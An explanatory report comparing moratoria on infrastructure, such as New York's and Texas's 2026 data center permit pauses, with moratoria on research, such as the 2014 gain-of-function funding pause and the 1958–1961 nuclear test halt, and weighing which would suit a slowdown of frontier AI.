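# Moratoria on infrastructure and moratoria on research: what each achieves, and which would suit a slowdown in frontier AI

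## What separates a moratorium on infrastructure from a moratorium on research?

A moratorium is a halt that the people imposing it declare to be temporary. The word first meant a deferral of payment in the law of debt, and lawyers later extended it to treaties, as Singh, Jaeckel and Ardron recount in *A Pause or Moratorium for Deep Seabed Mining in the Area?* (2025). States have since agreed to moratoria on commercial whaling and on mining in Antarctica.

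A moratorium on infrastructure stops the building of facilities, while a moratorium on research stops a kind of research, such as experiments that make viruses more dangerous or the editing of human embryos. Miklian's *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026) counts 603 moratoria and other restrictions that local governments have adopted on data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI systems, and 534 of them date from 2026. Both kinds of moratorium now figure in debates over frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at any given time. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in March 2026 to halt the construction of new data centers, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, and researchers have drafted a treaty that would restrict AI research itself.

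American land-use lawyers define "moratorium" narrowly. Bommarito's *Moratorium Nation* (2026), a survey of local halts on data centers, solar and wind farms and battery storage, says a development moratorium must be temporary, belong to an active planning process and address concerns that the government has identified. A halt that fails one of these tests is a permanent ban, an arbitrary freeze or an indefinite delay. International lawyers define the term more loosely. Singh and colleagues allow a moratorium to be indefinite and non-binding, but they distinguish it from a "precautionary pause", which states can end whenever they share the will to do so, and from a ban, which has no planned end. A formal moratorium has explicit conditions or a timeframe, and an agreed way of lifting it. In arms control, the word can mean simply a state's voluntary suspension of specific military activities,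 as in Cleobury's *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?* (2024).

Some scientists avoid the term "moratorium". The biologist David Baltimore, who chaired the first two international summits on human genome editing, said the summits' statements deliberately left it out because it is associated with "very firm rules", according to the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. But a pledge can stop work as effectively as a law if scientists keep it, so a comparison has to include laws, withheld permits and funds, and voluntary pledges.

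### The four parts, and what the trigger counts

The drafters of a moratorium must settle four things. The trigger is the feature that brings a project under the halt, and exemptions allow some of those projects to proceed. The means of enforcement might be a refused permit, a withheld grant, a prison sentence or only the embarrassment of breaking a promise. The lifting condition is the date, event, document or decision that ends the halt.

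New York's pause on permits for large data centers is an example of a moratorium on infrastructure. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environmental department to stop issuing discretionary permits to any data center able to use 50 megawatts or more, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The order exempts data centers that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care or education, among other uses. The pause lasts until another state department completes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no fixed deadline.

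One example of a moratorium on research is the funding pause that the U.S. Government (2014) announced on October 17 of that year. Federal agencies withheld new money from projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them through the respiratory route. Tests on naturally occurring viruses could go ahead unless they were likely to have that result, and the head of a funding agency could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security. The government only asked scientists with existing grants or private money to join voluntarily. The pause was to end when the government adopted a new policy, which officials hoped to do within a year.

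The two halts are structured in much the same way, and neither has an end date, but officials have to assess different things. In New York, an official reads the number of megawatts off an application, whereas a grant officer in 2014 had to predict what sort of virus an experiment would produce. Even the wording of that test was unclear. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* describes the pause as covering projects whose *intent* is to enhance a virus, but the government's own test was based on what the experiment could be expected to produce. A scientist who adapts a virus to mice to study a vaccine may not intend to make it spread more easily but still have good reason to expect that it will.

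An infrastructure moratorium is triggered by facilities or physical inputs, such as buildings, megawatts or chips, while a research moratorium is triggered by a type of research activity or its purpose. A physical trigger is easier to apply, but only if the text defines it, and many texts don't. Of the 348 American moratorium texts that Bommarito analyzed, most about data centers, 59 percent don't define the regulated use and 77 percent contain no exemptions. Among state data center bills that specify a size, the figure ranges from 1 megawatt in Virginia to 100 megawatts in Oklahoma and several other states (Rockefeller Institute, 2026).

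### Between the physical and the purposeful

Many halts fall between these two examples. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide rule against training AI systems with more than a set amount of compute. Compute is the amount of calculation available for, or used in, training or running AI models, and it is usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A cap on training compute resembles the virus pause in that it forbids something researchers do. But an inspector with honest figures for the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run could check compliance by multiplying them, without having to judge the researchers' intentions. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would complete about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

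Nuclear testing is an older case of the same mixture. A test is an experiment, but it releases energy that other countries can measure. In the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct tests with an explosive yield above 150 kilotons. The UN General Assembly has repeatedly called for a moratorium on tests of any size.

Other proposals restrict only the use of a technique. In 2019 Eric Lander and other scientists and ethicists called for a moratorium on heritable genome editing, in a text republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. Nations would voluntarily commit to approve no clinical use for a fixed period, and none afterwards unless certain conditions were met. The moratorium would cover making gene-edited children. It would not restrict laboratory research or the editing of non-reproductive cells, as the Hastings Center's *Moratorium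 on Human Genome Editing* points out, so scientists could keep improving the technique while it lasted.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues, uses the trigger least like a megawatt limit. Its article on research restricts work that would "materially advance" AI toward superintelligence or undermine the checks on compliance, so whoever applies it has to judge where a line of research leads. Drafters can also combine triggers. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which states forbid training above a compute threshold, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, and restrict research that would make the threshold less effective.

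The table orders the main cases roughly from physical triggers to triggers that depend on an activity's nature or direction.

| Moratorium | Years | Trigger | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US local data center moratoria | mostly 2025–2026 | Data centers, sometimes above a set size | Local governments withhold permits and other approvals |
| New York executive order | since 2026 | Data centers of 50 megawatts or more | State withholds environmental permits |
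| Federal data center bill | introduced 2026 | Construction of new data centers | Federal statute |
| Nuclear test moratoria | UN calls since 1969 | Nuclear explosions | Voluntary restraint by states |
| Training compute cap | proposed 2025–2026 | Training runs above a set number of FLOP | States monitor chips and data centers |
| Heritable genome editing moratorium | proposed 2019 | Creation of gene-edited children | States pledge to approve none |
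| US virus research pause | 2014–2017 | Experiments likely to enhance certain viruses | Federal agencies withhold new funding |
| Draft treaty's AI research limits | proposed 2025 | Research that leads toward superintelligence or weakens verification | National prohibitions, with international monitoring |

### How to judge what a moratorium achieves

The number of moratoria adopted is a poor guide to their effect. Miklian distinguishes between a government adopting a restriction, the restriction binding a particular project, the project being delayed, and the project being permanently abandoned. In March 2026, the city council of Birmingham, Alabama, paused applications for data centers of 20 megawatts or more, but two projects already in permitting remained under the old rules.

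One has to begin, then, with the share of the activity that the rule covers. The next quantity is the share of the covered activity that really stops, because waivers and breaches keep some of it going. After that comes displacement, the movement of halted activity to another place, actor, method or source of funding. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* mentions a data center project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line. Multiplying these together gives the net effect:

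Net effect = covered activity × share stopped × (1 − share displaced)

Suppose, with invented figures, that developers plan 4,000 megawatts of data centers in a state and that a moratorium covers 2,500 of them. Waivers let two fifths of the covered capacity proceed, so the moratorium stops 1,500 megawatts in the state. Developers then rebuild 70 percent of that in neighbouring states. The net reduction is 2,500 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 450 megawatts, about 11 percent of the original plans. The same calculation works for grants or experiments, but research results can be shared in a way that buildings can't, so if one laboratory continues and publishes, the laboratories that stopped can read the paper.

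The formula leaves out time. If developers build the missing 450 megawatts eighteen months later, the moratorium has caused an eighteen-month delay but no permanent reduction. A delay may also be shorter than it looks if capacity builds up during the halt and allows a jump at the end (an overhang).

It also leaves out the purpose of the halt, which determines how much displacement matters. Hochul's order is meant to allow time for a study, and a good study would achieve that purpose even if every megawatt were eventually built. Residents who want a noisy building away from their homes succeed if it moves to the next county. Someone who wants to slow AI gains nothing from that move, because the chips do the same work in either place.

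The share stopped is the hardest term to estimate, because it depends on what people would have done without the moratorium. Miklian compared 110 data center projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the project's announcement with 788 other projects. By October 2026, builders had started on 16 percent of the first group and 47 percent of the second. But developers had announced 86 of the 110 only that year, so those projects had had ten months at most to break ground. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and allowed for their size, the gap shrank to 7.89 percentage points. The 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of 16.75 points to an increase of 1.99, so the data are compatible with no effect.

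Developers had cancelled 24 of the 110 projects, but ten of these apparent successes came before the restriction, and another six came in the same month. Trouble with financing or a grid connection can end a project before any council votes. The 110 also include a project in Independence, Missouri, that the city had expressly exempted, because Miklian matched projects to restrictions by county.

Work stopped by a moratorium is harder to trace in research than in infrastructure. Infrastructure developers announce projects and file applications, so an analyst at least has a list to start from. A research funding agency can count the grants it refused, but nobody has a list of the proposals that scientists decided not to write.

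### Compute, algorithms and data

AI progress has several sources, so which activity to measure is less obvious than when counting megawatts or grants. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, uses the usual three: compute, algorithms and data. Compute depends on chips and the buildings and electricity that keep them working. Algorithms are the methods developers use to design and train a model. Data is the text, code, images and other material the model learns from.

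Developers use compute to train models and to run them. In training, they pass data through a model and adjust its internal numbers, often many billions of them, to improve its outputs. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes little compute per answer but a great deal in total when millions of people use it.

An infrastructure moratorium slows growth in the compute available for both training and running AI systems, by delaying new chips or the places to put them. Chips already in use could keep running. A cap on training compute is more selective. Under the regime in *The Closing Window*, people could keep running existing systems, on the grounds that these are not catastrophically dangerous. If developers had already built a system that was, the authorities would have to monitor inference as well.

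A research moratorium restricts work on algorithms. In Scher's account, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to give up frontier research but could still offer their existing models to customers. That distinction is getting harder to maintain because the companies are automating their own research, so a model already in use may also be used to develop its successor. An infrastructure moratorium does not prevent developers from collecting better training data, and a research moratorium does so only if its drafters include data collection.

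Researchers disagree about whether either kind of moratorium would be enough alone. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argues that an agreement needs both chip controls and research restrictions, because better algorithms and data would continue to advance AI even if compute were frozen. Suppose, for illustration, that improved methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year. After three years, an unchanged cap would permit a model with capabilities that once required eight times the permitted FLOP. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes a global moratorium on AI chip production, under which limits on algorithmic research would help but might not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades. That plan starts from the possibility that industry has not yet built the hardware dangerous AI would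 require, which becomes less likely with every year of chip production.

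## How does each kind of rule decide what is forbidden?

New York's data center moratorium, Executive Order 62, which Governor Hochul signed in July 2026, pauses permits for facilities that consume or can consume 50 megawatts or more. To be covered, a facility must also hold servers or other computing or telecommunications equipment and handle data around the clock, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Facilities on the same site or on adjoining sites count together, so a developer should not be able to exempt a 90-megawatt campus by splitting it in two. Because the order also counts what a facility can consume, a data center that plans to draw 35 megawatts in its first year is still covered if its equipment could draw 60.

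The order came in response to a long queue of data centers waiting to connect to the grid. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) reports that by May 2026 developers had asked New York's grid operator to connect nearly 12,000 megawatts of data centers, and that more than 8,000 of those megawatts had joined the queue in 2025.

### Which permits stop

The order directs the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to set aside applications for discretionary permits, which officials have some choice about approving. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) mentions permits concerning wetlands, air, water and stormwater. The order doesn't forbid building, and ministerial approvals, which officials must grant once an applicant meets fixed conditions, continue as before. Davis Polk tells clients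 that a project still has "a clear path forward" if it needs only a registration from the department, or coverage under one of the state's general permits for discharging water.

The order does not cover local permits either, so a 200-megawatt data center that needed only zoning approval and a building permit could in principle go ahead. Some towns have imposed their own moratoria. East Fishkill, where a developer had proposed a one-gigawatt site, adopted a three-year moratorium, according to *Hochul highlights data center permit pause, plans to protect utility customers* (2026). Orangetown passed one in August that exempts a second data center the company DataBank already had before the planning board, according to Guerra (2026) in *Hudson Valley residents dissatisfied with data center moratorium*.

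A project that does need a discretionary state permit can continue under the old rules if the department declared its application complete before July 14. If the application was still missing a document, the project waits. Two identical data centers can get opposite treatment because one developer finished the paperwork a week sooner, and Davis Wright Tremaine count this among the order's unsettled legal questions. DLA Piper point out that the order doesn't protect projects already under way, so a half-built campus could stall if its next phase needs a new state permit. Renewals of existing permits are probably safe. Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, find nothing in the text that halts them, though they advise builders to ask the department before relying on that reading.

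Kosek and Lee also highlight a small but important clause. Before the department declares any application complete, it may require the applicant to state in writing whether the project is a data center. A developer who files for a "technology park" therefore can't avoid the pause just by leaving the words "data center" out of the application.

Another agency, the Department of Public Service, must carry out the study that ends the halt. The study must also cover noise and the burden on disadvantaged communities, and the public must get a hearing first. Kosek and Lee say the department has twelve months to finish, but Phillips Lytle (2026), another law firm, notes that the limit of "up to one year" comes from the governor's press release and is not in the order. In early October, Hochul was still promoting the pause while her agencies worked on the rules to follow it.

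### The legislature's lower threshold

New York's legislature had passed its own halt, the *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (New York State Assembly, 2026, A11560), on June 4, about six weeks before the order. Hochul's office called it complex and in need of more work, and she issued the order instead of signing or vetoing the bill. She still hadn't acted on the bill by December 2, when *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reported that it was making its way to her desk.

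| | Executive Order 62 | Bill A11560 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 50 megawatts that a site uses or could use | Peak demand of 20 megawatts |
| Approvals halted | Discretionary permits from the environmental department | Every new permit, registration or license from that department |
| Projects spared | Those with applications complete before July 14, 2026 | Those under construction by the day the law takes effect, plus renewals and modifications |
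| Exempt uses | Mainly manufacturing, research, education or medical care | Manufacturing, and research at sites under a public research institution's control |
| End | Submission of the final study, with no fixed date | One year after the law takes effect |

The choice between 20 and 50 megawatts is a judgment about where harm begins. In *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, Assemblymember Kelles, one of the bill's sponsors, argues for the lower figure, saying that a facility below 50 megawatts can still do significant economic and environmental damage. A lawyer interviewed for Bisnow's *Data Center Moratorium On Gov. Hochul's Desk* called 20 megawatts "a pretty low bar" that would probably catch nearly every data center development. If that is right, the bill's threshold hardly separates large projects from small ones, and the bill comes close to a general halt on new data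 centers.

The bill and the order each close a gap that the other leaves open. The bill closes the ministerial route, because it halts registrations along with everything else the department issues. But it adds facilities together only if they are at the same site and under common ownership or control, whereas the order also counts adjoining sites. Two neighbouring 19-megawatt halls with separate owners would seem to fall outside the bill, and so might two halls with one owner on adjacent plots.

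Even specialists can misread these texts. The version of the bill that the Assembly printed on June 1 has no exemption for hospitals, and its research exemption covers only facilities that a public research institution owns, operates or controls. But the law firm DLA Piper writes that both measures exempt facilities for manufacturing, research, education and medical care.

### Building to the number

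Any numerical threshold gives people a reason to stay just under it. Davis Polk, for example, advise clients at an early stage to consider whether they could restructure a project below 50 megawatts or fit it within one of the exemptions. Foley & Lardner warn that a project trimmed to 49 megawatts would still be covered if the governor and legislature later settled on a threshold of 20.

So far this is advice, and there seems to be no confirmed case of a New York developer shrinking a project to avoid the pause. The nearest candidate is Blockfusion's planned campus in Niagara Falls, with a first phase of 25 megawatts and later phases that would take it past 50. DC Byte's *What New York’s Data Center Moratorium Means for the Wider US Market* says that building in phases is unlikely to avoid the pause. Developers also build in phases for ordinary reasons, such as spreading the cost and waiting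 for power, so a small first phase is weak evidence of an attempt to avoid the pause.

There is just as little evidence of early filing. The order took effect the day Hochul signed it, so developers could not rush to file after the signing, although the legislature's vote in June had given them some warning. The unsigned bill gives developers a stronger reason to hurry, because it would exempt any data center whose construction had begun by its effective date. Projects between 20 and 50 megawatts can still get state permits today, so their developers have had since June to break ground before a signature shuts them out. Someone could check construction records to see whether any have hurried for that reason.

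### Predicting what an experiment will produce

The federal virus pause of 2014 had no numerical threshold for what was forbidden. "Gain-of-function research" in the broad sense means any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, which includes a lot of ordinary biology. Officials wanted to halt a small and alarming part of it. Experiments on the spread of bird flu between mammals had been controversial since 2011, and in the summer of 2014 a series of accidents at federal laboratories, one involving anthrax, made the government's safety assurances harder to believe.

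The definition in the government's notice combines two tests. The first is whether a proposal concerns influenza, MERS or SARS, which anyone can check. A project on Ebola, for example, was outside the pause. The second is whether the work is "reasonably anticipated" to make the virus more harmful or more transmissible, which requires a forecast. A reviewer has to know the virus, the method and the earlier results well enough to predict what the experiment will probably yield, and then decide how likely such a change must be to count as "reasonably anticipated".

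The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, identified 18 projects that the pause affected. It soon exempted seven of them, including work on MERS, a disease for which scientists lacked good laboratory animals to test drugs and vaccines on. One can read the exemptions as a sensible safeguard, but they also suggest that the definition covered a good deal of work that officials didn't want to stop once they had looked at it closely.

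Because the government withheld only its own money, a company or a foundation could lawfully pay for an experiment that NIH would not. In that respect the virus pause resembles New York's order, which acts only through the state permit and doesn't affect work that can proceed without one.

### The Wuhan grant

The most disputed decision under the pause was to let a project go ahead. EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit in New York, held an NIH grant to study coronaviruses in bats, and passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. In May 2016 officials at the NIH institute in charge of the grant wrote to EcoHealth that some of the planned work appeared to fall under the pause. EcoHealth replied that it did not expect the altered viruses to become more dangerous, partly because nobody had shown that the bat virus they were based on caused disease in people. By early July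 the officials had accepted this, but they required the researchers to stop and report it if an altered virus grew better than the original by more than a set multiple.

That condition relied on a measurement instead of a forecast. Officials could not be sure what the experiments would produce, so they chose a number to check the results against afterwards. But the researchers themselves had to take the measurement and report it, and according to correspondence that The Intercept published in 2021, EcoHealth had proposed the condition.

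In October 2021 NIH told Congress that an altered virus had made mice sicker than the original did in one experiment, and that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly. EcoHealth said it had reported the result in 2018. NIH still held that the work had not met the definition, and added that the viruses were too distant genetically to have become the one that causes COVID-19. Some scientists reject NIH's reading of its own rule, including Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, who has argued for years that the Wuhan work was exactly what the pause described.

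Much of the public dispute has been about which definition of gain-of-function research to use. In May 2024, a congressional subcommittee asked Lawrence Tabak, then NIH's principal deputy director, whether the agency had funded such research in Wuhan. He said that it had in the generic sense, but that the work was not of the kind the rules covered. His distinction is fair, because the generic sense is too broad to be useful in a moratorium. But it doesn't settle whether the 2016 forecast was reasonable. The result in mice is evidence against the officials on that point, but not proof, since a reasonable forecast can still turn out badly.

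The process was weak whichever side is right. The scientists who wanted to do the planned experiments knew the most about them, and the people who ruled on the question worked for the institute that had chosen to fund them. Such an arrangement can favor permission even if everyone acts in good faith. An outside reviewer would have had less of a stake, but would still have depended on the applicants for much of the information.

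### From a pause to a review, and back to a pause

NIH lifted the funding pause in December 2017. Its parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services, replaced the pause with a framework for reviewing certain proposals before funding them. Review was not limited to the three viruses named in the pause, but it applied only to work expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen". A potential pandemic pathogen is one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. Surveillance and vaccine development were exempt.

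Only four projects went through this review. Two of them, both on bird flu, won approval in 2018, and most people learned of it when *Science* broke the story the following February. The total could be low because very few scientists propose such experiments, or equally because the funding institutes, which decided what to send up for review, sent very little. Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office gave some support to the second explanation in January 2023, when they found that the department had never set a standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant, though the phrase had been in use since 2014.

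The Biden administration issued a broader policy in May 2024. It required the scientist leading a project to first assess whether the rules applied. A committee at the scientist's institution would then check that assessment, and the federal funder would review it last. On May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, such as China and Iran, and to suspend federally funded work of that kind elsewhere until a new policy was ready.

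The 2025 definition covers research on any infectious agent or toxin if the research could have significant consequences for society and seeks or achieves one of seven listed outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible. This test depends on what the scientists intend or produce, whereas the 2014 notice relied on what a reasonable person would expect. An experiment with an innocent aim and a foreseeable bad result fell under the 2014 wording from the start, but might not fall under the 2025 wording until the result appeared.

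NIH asked its grant holders to report which of their projects might qualify, and in July 2025 it suspended dozens, including tuberculosis studies, which the first pause had never covered. The order had given the White House science office 120 days to write the replacement policy, but that deadline passed in early September with no policy in place. This was the second time in about a decade that a halt had outlasted its short timetable.

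### How far the contrast holds

The two cases support the expectation that a physical trigger is easier to apply. Two officials who read the same grid application will agree on whether it exceeds 50 megawatts, whereas the officials handling the Wuhan grant changed their answer in about six weeks. A megawatt figure for an unbuilt data center is also a prediction, and it comes from an interested party. But the developer has to give the grid operator a figure to get power, and understating it would leave the site with too little electricity to run.

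That trigger is convenient, but it matches the harms only loosely. Electricity demand is a reasonable guide to one of Hochul's concerns, the cost of upgrading the grid, but a poor guide to water use, noise or air pollution, which depend on the cooling system, the neighbours and the source of the power. A 45-megawatt data center with its own gas turbines beside a school is below the threshold, while a 55-megawatt one running on hydropower in an industrial park is above it. Electricity demand also doesn't show what the computers are for, since the same 50 megawatts could train a frontier AI model, store medical records or stream films. For anyone worried about AI, the trigger would halt a lot of harmless computing and permit some of the harmful kind.

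The virus definition targeted the harm itself, and a perfectly informed reviewer could have applied it while blocking little harmless research, but the actual reviewers had incomplete knowledge and often had a stake in the decision.

The exemptions weaken this contrast. New York's order exempts a facility from the pause if its operators use it *primarily* for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, which cannot be metered. An official has to determine what the computers will do, how to divide up a building with several uses, and what happens if the use changes after the permit is granted. Research is a difficult category because companies that develop AI models also call much of their work research, often with good reason. Davis Polk's summary lists quantum computing and biomedical work among the exempt kinds of research, along with accredited universities and Empire AI, a consortium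 with its own exemption. Foley & Lardner describe the exemption as covering "specified research", so an AI company could not safely assume that it qualified, but it could argue that it did.

The legislature's bill handles this better. A facility must both be under the control of a public research institution and serve research purposes, and an official can check the first condition from ownership records and contracts. Drafters can also put a checkable condition in a research rule. Reviewers applying the 2014 notice could start with whether a project involved one of the three listed viruses, and the growth limit in the Wuhan grant was an attempt to add another such condition.

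Even when a site's capacity in megawatts is clear, whether the order covers it can depend on the definition of a data center. Two weeks after the order, *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* (Misdary, 2026) reported on a bitcoin mine on Seneca Lake, once called Greenidge and now Vulcan. The mine has a capacity of 107 megawatts and runs more than 20,000 computers continuously. Its owner wants another 200 megawatts from the grid to turn it into an AI data center. A lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice sees little difference between the current use and the planned one. The order halts permits for the "construction or expansion" of data centers, but the environmental department would not say whether it applied to Vulcan, only that it had received no new application for the change of use. If the mine already counts as a data center, the extra 200 megawatts look like an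 expansion. If it doesn't, officials have to decide whether putting AI chips in an existing building counts as construction.

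## Who can tell when the rule is broken, and who must act?

However a moratorium defines its trigger, somebody has to notice a breach and somebody has to respond. The word "enforceable" covers both detection and response, but often only one of them works well. In 2026 Texas approved construction work for data centers during a pause on their permits, and the evidence was in the state's own public records for weeks before officials acted on it. China sent a scientist to prison for editing human embryos, but the authorities seem to have learned of his experiment only after twins were born.

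### The Texas permit pause

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told the state's utility regulator and its grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), to audit every data center seeking to connect to the grid. The audit had to be complete before any project moved forward, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). The law firm Jones Day's *Texas pauses data center approvals for statewide audit stops short of ban* (2026) notes that the directive left unclear whether a project could proceed once it had passed its own audit or had to wait until all the others had been audited.

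On September 21 Abbott extended the halt to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which issues permits for air pollution and for stormwater runoff from construction sites. He told the commission to stop issuing "all permits related to data center projects" until ERCOT completed its review. His order was broader than New York's, which covers only discretionary permits.

Four weeks later, two advocacy groups, FracTracker Alliance and Public Citizen, published a review of the commission's records that counted 35 permitting actions for data center projects since the governor's letter (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*). The commission had fast-tracked 14 applications or assigned engineers to them, approved stormwater coverage for 11 projects, certified emissions estimates for seven and issued public notices for three. On September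 22, the day after the letter, it had mailed notices of preliminary approval to three large projects, including a data center in Hubbard that would generate its own power.

The figure of 35 overstates the number of breaches. Abbott's press secretary replied that the pause applied to approving permits, not processing them. On that reading, an engineer could keep reviewing an application as long as nobody signed it. The reading is defensible, though it would let projects advance during the pause. The 11 stormwater approvals are much harder to excuse, because a builder needs one to begin clearing and grading a large site, so each allowed physical work to start.

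The press secretary nevertheless said that "no permits have been approved". The same day, October 19, the commission's interim director wrote to Abbott that staff were screening applications and had paused those covered by the directive. *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits* (Foxhall, 2026) reports that by the next day the commission had suspended the stormwater permits Public Citizen had identified.

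Both statements may have been sincere. To get stormwater coverage, a company submits a notice of intent through the commission's online filing system, and the software approves it automatically, without a decision by anyone at the commission. It seems that nobody had thought to switch the software off. Gault (2026), in *Portal Texas Used to ‘Rubber Stamp’ Data Centers Down*, found 17 permits that had changed from active to suspended, more than the 11 in the groups' count. Sam Law, a researcher at FracTracker, told him the system had still been issuing approvals that Monday and Tuesday, including for OpenAI and Amazon.

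On October 21 the commission announced that it had disabled automatic filing, which had also handled many other kinds of permit. Applicants now had to submit on paper so that staff could work out which projects were data centers. In Foxhall's *TCEQ shuts down permit filing system amid data center dispute* (2026), Law says that a regulator that cannot tell which permits belong to data centers needs a moratorium "backed by legislation". New York's drafters had foreseen part of this problem, and their order lets officials demand a written statement of whether a project is a data center.

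Even then the halt was partial. Larned (2026) reported in *TCEQ suspends stormwater approvals, other data center-related reviews appear unchanged* that emissions certifications and pollution notices for the structures that support data centers appeared to continue as before. Law also worried that contractors used to automatic approval would not hear of the suspensions and would keep building. That is a fair worry about any halt that works through paperwork, because changing a registry entry doesn't stop construction unless an inspector visits the site.

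Abbott lost reelection on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new protections. Two days later ERCOT told regulators that 433 of 465 projects had answered its questions about their effects on nearby communities. On November 13 the governor's office notified the commission that ERCOT had finished collecting this information, and by November 16 approvals had resumed. One of the first was an air permit for a gas plant of about 750 megawatts to serve a SpaceX data center, according to Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*.

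ERCOT had not yet published its full findings, which were due on December 10, a week before a regulators' meeting. Abbott's letter said the halt would last until ERCOT "completes its review", and Foxhall's *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (2026) describes community impacts as only one of several matters he had asked it to examine. Gathering answers to a questionnaire is a stage of a review, and only a generous reading would count it as completing one. But Abbott had written the condition himself, and no one else had to agree that it had been met. He lifted the pause nine days later than Hinojosa had predicted during the campaign, when she said he would do it the day after the election.

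The breach in Texas was easy to see because permits are public records. Two nonprofits found the approvals in four weeks without special access, but they could not revoke a permit, only embarrass the people who could. That worked for the stormwater permits, probably helped by an election two weeks away. It failed in November, when Public Citizen's demand that the commissioners resign had no visible effect on the governor, who was leaving anyway.

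### The nuclear test halt of 1958–1961

A nuclear test leaves traces that a rival government can detect from abroad. An explosion in the atmosphere throws out radioactive debris that drifts across borders, and instruments can also pick up the pressure wave in the air. The United States learned of the first Soviet bomb in 1949 when an American aircraft collected some of its debris on a filter over the Pacific.

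When a nuclear bomb explodes underground, most of the debris stays there, and the main evidence is a tremor. Seismographs can record it from far away, but they also record thousands of earthquakes a year. The smaller the bomb, the harder it is for seismologists to tell its tremor from an earthquake. In September 1957 the United States conducted the Rainier test, firing a 1.7-kiloton bomb in a tunnel in Nevada. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons program and wanted to continue testing, at first said that the most distant station to detect the explosion was about 250 miles away. The journalist I. F. Stone found that a station in Alaska, more than 2,000 miles away, had also recorded it, and the commission corrected its statement.

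In the summer of 1958 scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out what a monitoring network could detect. They concluded that some 170 stations on land and ten ships could identify explosions down to about five kilotons, provided that inspectors could visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. President Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year from October 31, when negotiations on a treaty would open, and Britain made the same offer. The Soviet Union tested two more bombs in the first days of November and then stopped.

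Nobody built the network. The halt rested on parallel public statements, and each government watched the others with the equipment it already had. Meanwhile, the scientific case for monitoring weakened. In January 1959, American officials announced that data from their latest underground tests made explosions harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had supposed. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then calculated that firing a bomb in a very large cavity could muffle its tremor by a factor of about 300, so a 30-kiloton bomb would look like a 100-ton one. In 1966, an American experiment in a Mississippi salt dome produced a factor nearer 70. That is still a large reduction, although a government that wanted to cheat would also have to dig the huge cavity in secret.

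Some experiments were too small for any foreign instrument to detect. From January 1960, with Eisenhower's secret approval, scientists at Los Alamos carried out about 35 "hydronuclear" experiments to learn whether a weapon could go off in an accident. In each one they let a bomb's core begin a chain reaction, which released less nuclear energy than half a pound of explosive would. Eisenhower held that these were not nuclear weapon tests. He may have been right, but the Soviet government had no way of learning about the experiments, so it could not disagree.

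The promise itself also became looser. In December 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing once the year ended, though it would give notice first. Khrushchev said that the Soviet Union would not test unless the Western powers did. France had made no promise to either of them and exploded its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume, with the French tests among its reasons, and it fired the first bomb on September 1. The United States followed underground two weeks later. The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, gives these yearly totals:

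| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 0 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 | 2 | 71 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 | 1 | 178 |

More nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year. The Soviet series of autumn 1961 included the largest bomb ever exploded, at about 50 megatons, and its pace shows that preparations had gone on for months. American intelligence missed them. Seismographs and air filters can detect an explosion but not preparations at a test site.

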